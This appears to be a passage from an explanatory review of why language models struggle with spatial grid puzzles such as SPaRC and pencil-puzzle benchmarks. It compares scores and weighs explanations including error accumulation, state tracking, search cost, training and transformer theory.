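A copy of the benchmark's leaderboard dated 12 November 2026 lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 97.6% and GPT-5.5 at 83.3%. These percentages give some indication of which puzzles each model faced. Fable 5's score fits 82 of 84 puzzles but no whole number out of 30 or 300, so the model probably had the checker and the same 84 puzzles as GPT-5.2 in March. GPT-5.5's setting is less certain because its score fits 70 of 84, 25 of 30 and 250 of 300.

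If Fable 5 did solve 82 of 84 puzzles, the 95% interval for its solve rate is 92% to 99%. The best score on the same puzzles in March was 56%. Some of the improvement may come from fewer broken connections, since GPT-5.2 lost 29 of its runs to them.

The 84 puzzles are also unevenly divided among the 20 kinds. The error rates Waugh reports imply that 36 of them belong to the four kinds in the smaller test (LITS, Light Up, Yajilin and Sashigane). The other 16 kinds have three puzzles each. A model that is good at those four kinds therefore has an advantage.

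Memorization is a more serious concern than it was in March. Waugh argued that models were unlikely to have seen the solutions, because people on puzz.link consider it bad manners to post them. But the benchmark's release included step-by-step solutions to all 62,231 puzzles from which the 300 were chosen. Anthropic released Fable 5 three months later. There is no evidence that it was trained on these solutions, but Waugh's reason for thinking it unlikely no longer holds.

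Nobody has established how well people do on the benchmark. Its puzzles were made for human solvers, so people can presumably solve them, but Waugh reports no human accuracy or solving times. Fable 5's score of 97.6% therefore doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than a skilled person, and the score can't be compared directly with people's 98% on SPaRC.

### Keeping earlier reasoning

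When a model works in many steps, its success may also depend on whether it can keep its earlier reasoning. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, not just on how many games it solves.

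Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with a provider adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists 100% for the model. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra:

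| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, accuracy generally rose with effort, apart from the drop at the low setting. With the adapter, accuracy was almost the same at every effort level, and the runs cost less at each one. The model therefore probably spent much of the extra effort in the standard setup rediscovering what it had already worked out.

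OpenAI found a similar effect with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same measure.

This may explain GPT-OSS 120B's losses in Spatial-Gym, where it planned the same route again between moves. The repetition suggests that the software discarded the model's reasoning after each move. If so, the model had to rebuild its plan about 15 times per puzzle. A version of Spatial-Gym that keeps the reasoning would test this directly.

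ARC-AGI-3 also requires the solver to discover the rules, which pencil puzzles provide. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, which scored 83.3% on the pencil puzzles. Success on one kind of grid puzzle is therefore a poor guide to success on another, at least when the second also requires discovering the rules.

### Writing a solver program

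A model that can run code can write a program to search for the solution instead of searching for it in its own reasoning. Its task is then to translate the puzzle's rules into code correctly.

For a SPaRC puzzle, the program could give each side of each square a variable x, equal to 1 if the line uses that side and 0 if it does not. Several rules then become short equations. In the simple case where the symbols and endpoints sit as described, they are:

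- **Gap on a side:** x = 0.
- **Dot on a side:** x = 1.
- **Square with k triangles:** x(top) + x(right) + x(bottom) + x(left) = k.
- **Start and end corners:** the line uses exactly one of the sides that meet there.
- **Every other corner:** the line uses either none or two of the sides that meet there.

These equations still allow a separate closed loop on the grid, so the program needs another rule to exclude loops. It also needs a region number for each square. Two neighbouring squares have the same number if the line doesn't run between them. Squares with stones of different colours must have different numbers. For stars, the program must count the symbols in each region, and for polyominoes it must try ways of fitting the shapes together.

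A general solver can then search for the solution. A SAT solver, for example, looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions. It sets one variable, works out what follows and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Waugh used this type of solver to solve the pencil puzzles. A program can also prove that a solution is the only one by adding a condition that forbids it and showing that no other solution remains.

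SPaRC's grids are small enough to solve by a cruder method, the exhaustive search that Kaesberg and colleagues used to generate the puzzles. A program that tested a million lines per second would check the 576 million corner-to-corner lines of the largest grid in under ten minutes, and it would be much faster if it abandoned each line as soon as the line broke a rule. A model that could write and run such a program correctly would therefore solve level 5 puzzles easily.

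Any failure would likely come from translating the puzzle into code. A model might let polyominoes rotate, which SPaRC forbids, or assume that a star can pair only with another star. The program would then return a wrong line or report that the puzzle has no solution. Testing the answer with the same code would not reveal the mistake, but an independent checker would. R1 70B's final check of its dots puzzle had this problem because it used the same swapped coordinates as its line.

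GPT-6 Astra built such programs without being told the rules when ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, a setup where it could write and run code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a maze solver, then a program for combat and a third to predict the patrols' movements. It used a fourth program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

ARC Prize attributes the results in PRO-LONG to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people it tested had no code or scratch pad. In the setup without code, Astra wrote notes on object positions and planned sequences of moves in a compact notation of its own, a method partway between reasoning in words and programming.

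Solving a puzzle with a program shows that a model understood the rules well enough to express them exactly and could choose a suitable method. It doesn't show that the model could carry out the search itself. In Lawsen's test on Tower of Hanoi, models wrote a correct program for 15 disks, while others failed to list the moves for eight. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the puzzle solved, but it does when comparing models with the people in the SPaRC study, who had computing backgrounds and could probably have written a solver too.

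Waugh's benchmark had no tool for running code, so the models' gains with the checker in March came from their own choice of moves.

### Training on puzzles

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model on the puzzles themselves. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model tries each puzzle several times and a program compares each attempt with the others:

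advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a SPaRC puzzle and one succeeds. With Spatial-Gym's rewards of +1 for a solution and −1 for a failure, the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.66. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the choices that led to the solution.

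If all eight attempts at a puzzle fail, they all get the same reward, so training can't favor one over another and the model learns nothing. On SPaRC's hardest puzzles, levels 4 and 5, o4-mini failed all eight of its attempts about 97% of the time, so a model of similar ability would learn almost nothing from them.

Rewards for partial progress can help. Spatial-Gym's step rewards of 0.01 add up to at most 0.15 over 15 steps, which is small compared with the reward for solving the puzzle. But when every attempt fails, the attempts differ only in their step rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges those differences.

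The pencil-puzzle software supports this kind of training too. Its standard training environment, described in Approximate Labs' guide *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), gives a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle. The checker could supply a more detailed reward based on how many rules each move breaks, but this would need careful design because an almost empty board breaks few local rules and is still far from a solution. Training could also start with easy puzzles and move to harder ones as the model improves.

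Training appears to work on simple mazes. Kaesberg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dao and Vu, who trained a model first on worked examples and then with GRPO, after which it solved mazes step by step with 93% accuracy. The mazes contained only walls and open squares, so they resemble SPaRC puzzles that have only gaps. Even o4-mini solved 84% of those SPaRC puzzles without special training, so the result is little evidence that training helps with puzzles in which several rules interact.

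Kaesberg and colleagues also ran preliminary reinforcement learning experiments in Spatial-Gym, but their main results come from models without this extra training. Those results suggest that the type of training matters. When working step by step, three models of 32 to 49 billion parameters that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning each solved about twice as many puzzles as R1 Distill 32B, which learned by imitating a larger model. The models also differ in age and training data, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to reinforcement learning.

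### Small networks for one kind of puzzle

Some researchers have trained very small networks to solve a single kind of puzzle without using language. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Guan Wang, Jin Li and colleagues introduced one with 27 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as QwQ 32B. They trained it on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of especially hard Sudokus, and on many shuffled versions of those puzzles. It solved 55% of the test puzzles, while o3-mini, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none.

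Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design in *Less is More* (2025) and raised the score to 87.4% with about 5 million parameters. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model keeps a current answer y and a set of working values z, which it uses as a scratch pad. Given the puzzle x, it repeatedly applies the same small network f:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times

y ← f(y, z), once

The model then repeats the whole cycle, revising its last answer each time, so it can correct a wrong digit in a later cycle. A language model can't delete a token it has already written and has to correct itself in the text that follows. Repetition also lets a tiny network do a long computation, because it uses the same parameters many times.

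These networks are far more limited than a language model. They learn the rules of Sudoku only from solved examples, so they can't read the rules of a new puzzle and start solving it. They need separate training for each kind of task, and the best design also depends on the puzzle. The version that solved 87.4% of the Sudokus solved none of a set of 30 by 30 mazes, while another version solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. An ordinary Sudoku program solves such Sudokus almost instantly.

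Small networks do less well when they must infer a new rule for each task from a few examples, as in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, though the two scores may come from different sets of tasks.

SPaRC would pose another problem for this kind of network, because a puzzle can have up to 50 solutions. A Sudoku has only one, so training can compare every square with the correct digit. A network trained to copy one listed solution to a SPaRC puzzle would be penalized for finding another correct one. Training would need to use a checker instead of an answer key, or accept any of the known solutions.

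## Which explanations of the collapse hold up?

No single explanation accounts for all the results. The best-supported one is that models settle early on a wrong partial solution and their later search fails to correct it. Mistakes in reading the grid add to the failures. Random slips and the proven limits of the models' architecture explain less than they first appear to.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
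|---|---|
| Small errors build up | Accuracy falls steadily with the number of steps, and a fresh attempt often succeeds |
| The model loses track of the grid | Most failures disappear when software keeps track of the board |
| Searching in written text is inefficient | Models cope with small grids but run out of room on large ones |
| The architecture limits serial computation | Models fail without written reasoning and improve as they write more |
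| The puzzles are unfamiliar | Practice on similar puzzles raises scores |
| Training discourages revision | Models keep a wrong line even when they can undo it |

### Small errors

If a solver gets each step right with probability p and can't repair a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability, it completes 50 steps 61% of the time and 200 steps 13% of the time. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

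n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the achievable length ten times as long, which could be enough for a later model to solve puzzles on which an earlier one collapsed.

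*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how long models can carry out a task that needs no planning. Each model received a list that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. It was then given words from the list and had to report the running total of their numbers. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen 3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

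Reliability fell as the task went on, partly because earlier errors made later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this by replacing a model's earlier answers with invented ones. The more of the invented answers were wrong, the worse the model did at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the earlier answers were correct, did worse when some were wrong. The formula is therefore wrong to assume that errors are independent.

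With reasoning on, Qwen 3 models did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That does not fully rule out the problem for reasoning models on SPaRC, because the test kept the models' earlier answers in context but not the reasoning behind them. A model working on one puzzle still has all its mistaken reasoning in its context.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could add up in a single reply while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, Gemini's result would mean about one error in 540 steps. At that rate, a solver's success rate would fall to 1.1%, o4-mini's score at level 5, only after about 2,400 steps, and every SPaRC line has fewer than 100 positions.

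Looking up and adding numbers is easier than working out which squares a line has closed off, so models may slip more often on SPaRC. But o4-mini's results also suggest that slips in writing the line are a minor cause. It solved 84% of the puzzles that contain only gaps. If those lines take ten steps on average and every failure was a slip in writing, o4-mini would still complete 21% of 90-step lines at the same slip rate.

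The slips would therefore have to occur mostly during the search, which can take many more steps than the final line. They would also have to be random, but o4-mini failed some easy puzzles on all eight attempts, which random slips would rarely cause.

A more realistic version of the formula gives some steps more weight than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most tokens follow almost automatically from the text before them, while a few key tokens carry most of the risk:

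P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all other tokens. Suppose a model writes 20 key tokens, gets each wrong 5% of the time and makes no other errors. It succeeds 36% of the time, whether it writes 1,000 tokens in total or 10,000. With 40 key tokens, it succeeds 13% of the time.

This version suits SPaRC better because one choice, such as which side of a symbol to pass, can decide the whole puzzle. It also explains how accuracy can collapse while the amount of reasoning hardly changes. But nobody has identified the key decisions in SPaRC reasoning or measured their error rate, so the formula could fit almost any set of scores.

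*A model of errors in transformers* also describes accuracy with two numbers: a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens at each step. Its predictions closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on many tasks, with some exceptions. The theory covers repetitive tasks with one correct output, such as long arithmetic, but not searches in which the solver has to decide what to try.

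### Keeping track of the grid

Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* tests whether a model can follow movements it did not choose. Each task describes a square board with several particles in text, then lists 10 to 200 actions that move or rotate the particles or the whole board. The model must state where a particle is or which way it faces. GPT-5.4 scored 99% on the 330 tasks, so at least one model can keep track of a changing grid over more steps than any SPaRC line requires.

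Five models have scores on both SnorkelSpatial and SPaRC:

| Model | SnorkelSpatial | SPaRC, single answer in text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.7% | 21.6% |
| o3-mini | 37.9% | 8.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.5% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 1.6% |

If tracking were the main obstacle on SPaRC, the models' rankings on SPaRC and on tracking should roughly agree. Four of the models fit this pattern, but o4-mini did best in the 2025 SPaRC test and no better than GPT-4.1 at tracking. But its tracking score may be misleading. Eleven of the 33 models that Snorkel AI lists scored between 14% and 16%, which may be about what guessing achieves. They include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so some of these scores may reflect the test settings more than the models' ability.

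SnorkelSpatial supplies every move, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model can choose moves, apply rules that interact, or notice that a line has cut a region in two. GPT-5.4 has no published SPaRC score, so it's unclear how much its tracking helps on that benchmark.

Experiments in which software tracks the puzzle state for the model are more informative. Spatial-Gym kept track of the line for the models and offered them only legal moves, but their average accuracy hardly changed. In *TopoBench*, software kept the board for DeepSeek V3.2 and reported the remaining constraints, but the model still failed half of the hard Bridges puzzles.

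Tracking errors do occur. *TopoBench* found them in 47% of DeepSeek's 45 failed Bridges attempts, compared with 18% of failures across all the puzzles it labelled. To plant such errors, the researchers changed one bridge in each of the last three drawings of the board but left the list of moves intact. The paper suggests that DeepSeek could partly recover by comparing the drawings with the list. A planted rule violation left the drawing and the list in agreement, so the model could detect it only by checking the rules.

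The trouble may begin earlier, when a model reads the grid. In its unaided attempts, DeepSeek typically turned the drawing into a list of islands, possible bridges and equations, then worked from that list without redrawing the board. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek makes many of its mistakes during this conversion. A tool that redrew the board on request did not help. DeepSeek solved 21 of the 50 puzzles (42%) with the tool and 23 (46%) without it.

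### Searching in written text

o4-mini wrote about 9,100 tokens per puzzle. If it takes 100 tokens to write out a line of 20 positions, o4-mini had room for about 90 lines. That would cover all 12 corner-to-corner lines on a 2 by 2 grid several times over, about half of the 184 lines on a 3 by 3 grid, and about 1% of those on a 4 by 4 grid. On a 6 by 6 grid, it would cover one line in 6.4 million. A model can't solve the large puzzles by listing lines, so it has to use the symbols to rule out most of them.

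A shortage of tokens can't explain failures on the smallest grids. R1 70B, for example, failed a stars puzzle with only eleven valid paths. It was searching for a loop that the rules did not require, and more tokens would have helped only if it had stopped doing so.

A model that starts badly can in principle backtrack, but writing out the backtracking uses extra tokens. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) tested when this is worthwhile by training small transformers from scratch on two games. In Countdown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, which takes three operations, with 1,152 possible sequences. The other game was hard Sudoku, with about 20 of the 81 digits given.

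For each game, they trained two kinds of model:

- **Backtracking models** learned from the full record of a search program, including its dead ends. They wrote one long search of up to 4,096 tokens.
- **Direct models** learned only from the steps that led to a solution. They made many short, independent attempts and got credit if any one of them was correct.

Qin and colleagues gave direct and backtracking models the same amount of computation and tested them on 200 new puzzles from each game. The direct models did better on Countdown, and the backtracking models did better on Sudoku. The main models had 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, but the result held for models with 3 million to 144 million parameters.

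One long text takes more computation than several short ones of the same total length, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A text of T tokens requires T(T + 1)/2 comparisons, so one text of 4,096 tokens needs about eight times as many as eight texts of 512 tokens combined. Remembering what has already failed helps more in a longer search.

On Countdown, the backtracking model also learned from flawed examples. The program it imitated solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and the model made similar mistakes. At the largest budget, it solved 102 of the 200 test puzzles. A version trained on records that left out one intermediate step solved 124, so writing down every step had lowered the model's score.

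Qin and colleagues suspected that the number of successive choices explained the difference between the games. A Countdown puzzle needs three, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 squares to fill. To test this, they joined two Countdown puzzles into one, and the direct models' lead shrank and sometimes reversed. When they filled in ten more digits in each Sudoku, the backtracking model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the result at 17 million was unclear.

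SPaRC's larger grids require many successive choices, so backtracking should work better on them than short independent attempts. The 2025 results fit this, since extra attempts barely helped o4-mini at levels 4 and 5. But the comparison is loose, because o4-mini could already backtrack within each attempt, and Qin's models were tiny and were each trained on only one game.

*TopoBench* provides more direct evidence that larger models struggle to recover from a bad start. On Bridges, a planted wrong opening harmed DeepSeek more than any other mistake did. The opening was wrong from the first move but had not yet broken an obvious rule. The researchers tested only one model and two kinds of puzzle, but R1 70B's failed repairs on SPaRC's dots puzzles fit the same pattern.

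### What the theorems prove

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer passes its text through the same number of layers however hard the puzzle is, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. If a puzzle needs a longer chain of dependent steps than those layers can carry out, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what this design can compute. The basic limit is a class of problems called TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their size grows no faster than a polynomial of the input length. The circuits may use gates for "and", "or", "not" and "majority". The results below allow the model's numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the input length, n:

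| Tokens of written reasoning | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Only problems that take at most quadratic time |
| A polynomial of n | Exactly the problems that take polynomial time |

The last two rows apply to transformers with an idealized form of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens.

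A proof in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) explains why a logarithmic amount of reasoning adds no computational power. There are only polynomially many possible texts of that length, so a circuit can check them all in parallel, find the one the transformer would have written and read its answer. With longer reasoning, there are too many possible texts to check this way.

This matters for SPaRC because the rules for stones and stars depend on whether two squares are in the same region, so a solver must check whether a route connects them without crossing the line. *Let Me Think!* (2025) presents evidence that a transformer of fixed depth can't decide such connection problems in general without written reasoning, but this evidence depends on an unproven assumption about complexity classes. Nobody has proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all polynomial-time problems.

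The theory fits the results when models can't reason in writing. In the running-total test, the largest models failed at more than about six words per turn when they had to answer directly. On SPaRC, Qwen 3 14B did far worse with its reasoning turned off.

But the theorems apply as the input grows without limit, so they don't imply that reasoning models will fail on small grids. Any fixed grid size allows only finitely many puzzles, and a circuit could in principle store all the answers in an enormous table, so the theorems give no grid size at which failure must begin. The models in the SPaRC test also wrote a great deal. QwQ 32B averaged about 14,000 tokens, while the largest grid has 169 entries.

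A polynomial amount of reasoning also can't solve the NP-complete kinds of *Witness* puzzle at every size unless P equals NP. But the same limit applies to ordinary polynomial-time programs, and a program can solve every SPaRC puzzle.

A proof that some transformer can solve a problem also doesn't show that training will produce one that does. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) addresses only what transformers can compute, so it leaves open what they can learn. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting such results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

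### Familiarity and training

Models might do badly on SPaRC because they have seen few puzzles like it. o4-mini did best on puzzles with only gaps, which are ordinary mazes, but these are also easier than the other puzzles. Waugh's benchmark offers a better comparison. GPT-5.2 did much better there on Norinori than on Sudoku, even though Sudoku is far better known, so familiarity is not enough for a model to do well.

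Kaesberg and colleagues tested the effect of practice in a small experiment. They used reinforcement learning in Spatial-Gym to train Qwen 2.5 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on puzzles from levels 1 and 2. The training lasted 200 steps, and the model saw no worked solutions beforehand.

| | All | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.6% (13) | 8.1% (7) | 4.2% (5) | 0.8% (1) | 0% | 0% |
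| After training | 3.6% (18) | 9.3% (8) | 5.1% (6) | 2.5% (3) | 1.2% (1) | 0% |

They describe the gain as modest but consistent, and conclude that straightforward training of this kind can't overcome the puzzles' difficulty. The experiment is too small to support either claim. The gain was five puzzles out of 500, which could easily be chance. The model also began at about the level of random moves, which solve 12, so it had few successes to learn from. The experiment doesn't show how much practice would help a stronger model.

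The idea that training discourages revision remains a conjecture, because Kaesberg and colleagues did not compare models trained with different rewards.

Qin and colleagues did compare the effects of training, though only on Countdown. They gave both kinds of model further reinforcement learning on puzzles the models had already studied. The backtracking model's score rose from 51% to nearly 70%, well above the 57% scored by the program it had imitated, and its search followed the program's less closely. The direct model solved more puzzles on its first attempt, 82 of the 200. (The paper also gives this score as 42.5%, which would be 85.) But its attempts became more alike, so making many of them helped less.

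Reinforcement learning therefore does not always discourage revision. In this experiment, it improved the search of a model that could already backtrack and made the other model's attempts less varied. It is unknown whether training had either effect on o4-mini or GPT-OSS.

### Is something fundamental missing?

Kaesberg and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models would need "fundamental advances" in reasoning to match people. Their best evidence is that a clearer prompt and repeated attempts each closed part of the gap on easy puzzles but almost none of it at level 5. In 2026, they added that the step-by-step format did not close the gap either.

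Others attribute such failures to limits of effort, tools or testing. Sinha and colleagues argue that a model that makes a mistake late in a long task may still have understood the task. This is persuasive for Tower of Hanoi, where the method is known and the hard part is carrying it out, but less so for SPaRC, where most of the work is finding the method. The pencil-puzzle results are better evidence for such limits, because GPT-5.2 solved many more puzzles with more effort, and still more with a checker.

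The newest SPaRC scores don't clearly support either view. Qwen 3.5 27B solved nearly six times as many puzzles in 2026 as the slightly larger QwQ 32B had in 2025. Both models answered in one reply, without tools, so better testing conditions can't explain the gain. The likely causes are better training, longer reasoning or some memorization. The gain is evidence against the need for "fundamental advances" if the group meant a new kind of system, but it may be an example of such advances if they meant models that reason better.

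Researchers could separate these causes by testing one strong model on newly generated level 5 puzzles, changing only its reasoning effort in one test and only its access to a checker in another. They could then train the model on other SPaRC puzzles and repeat both tests.
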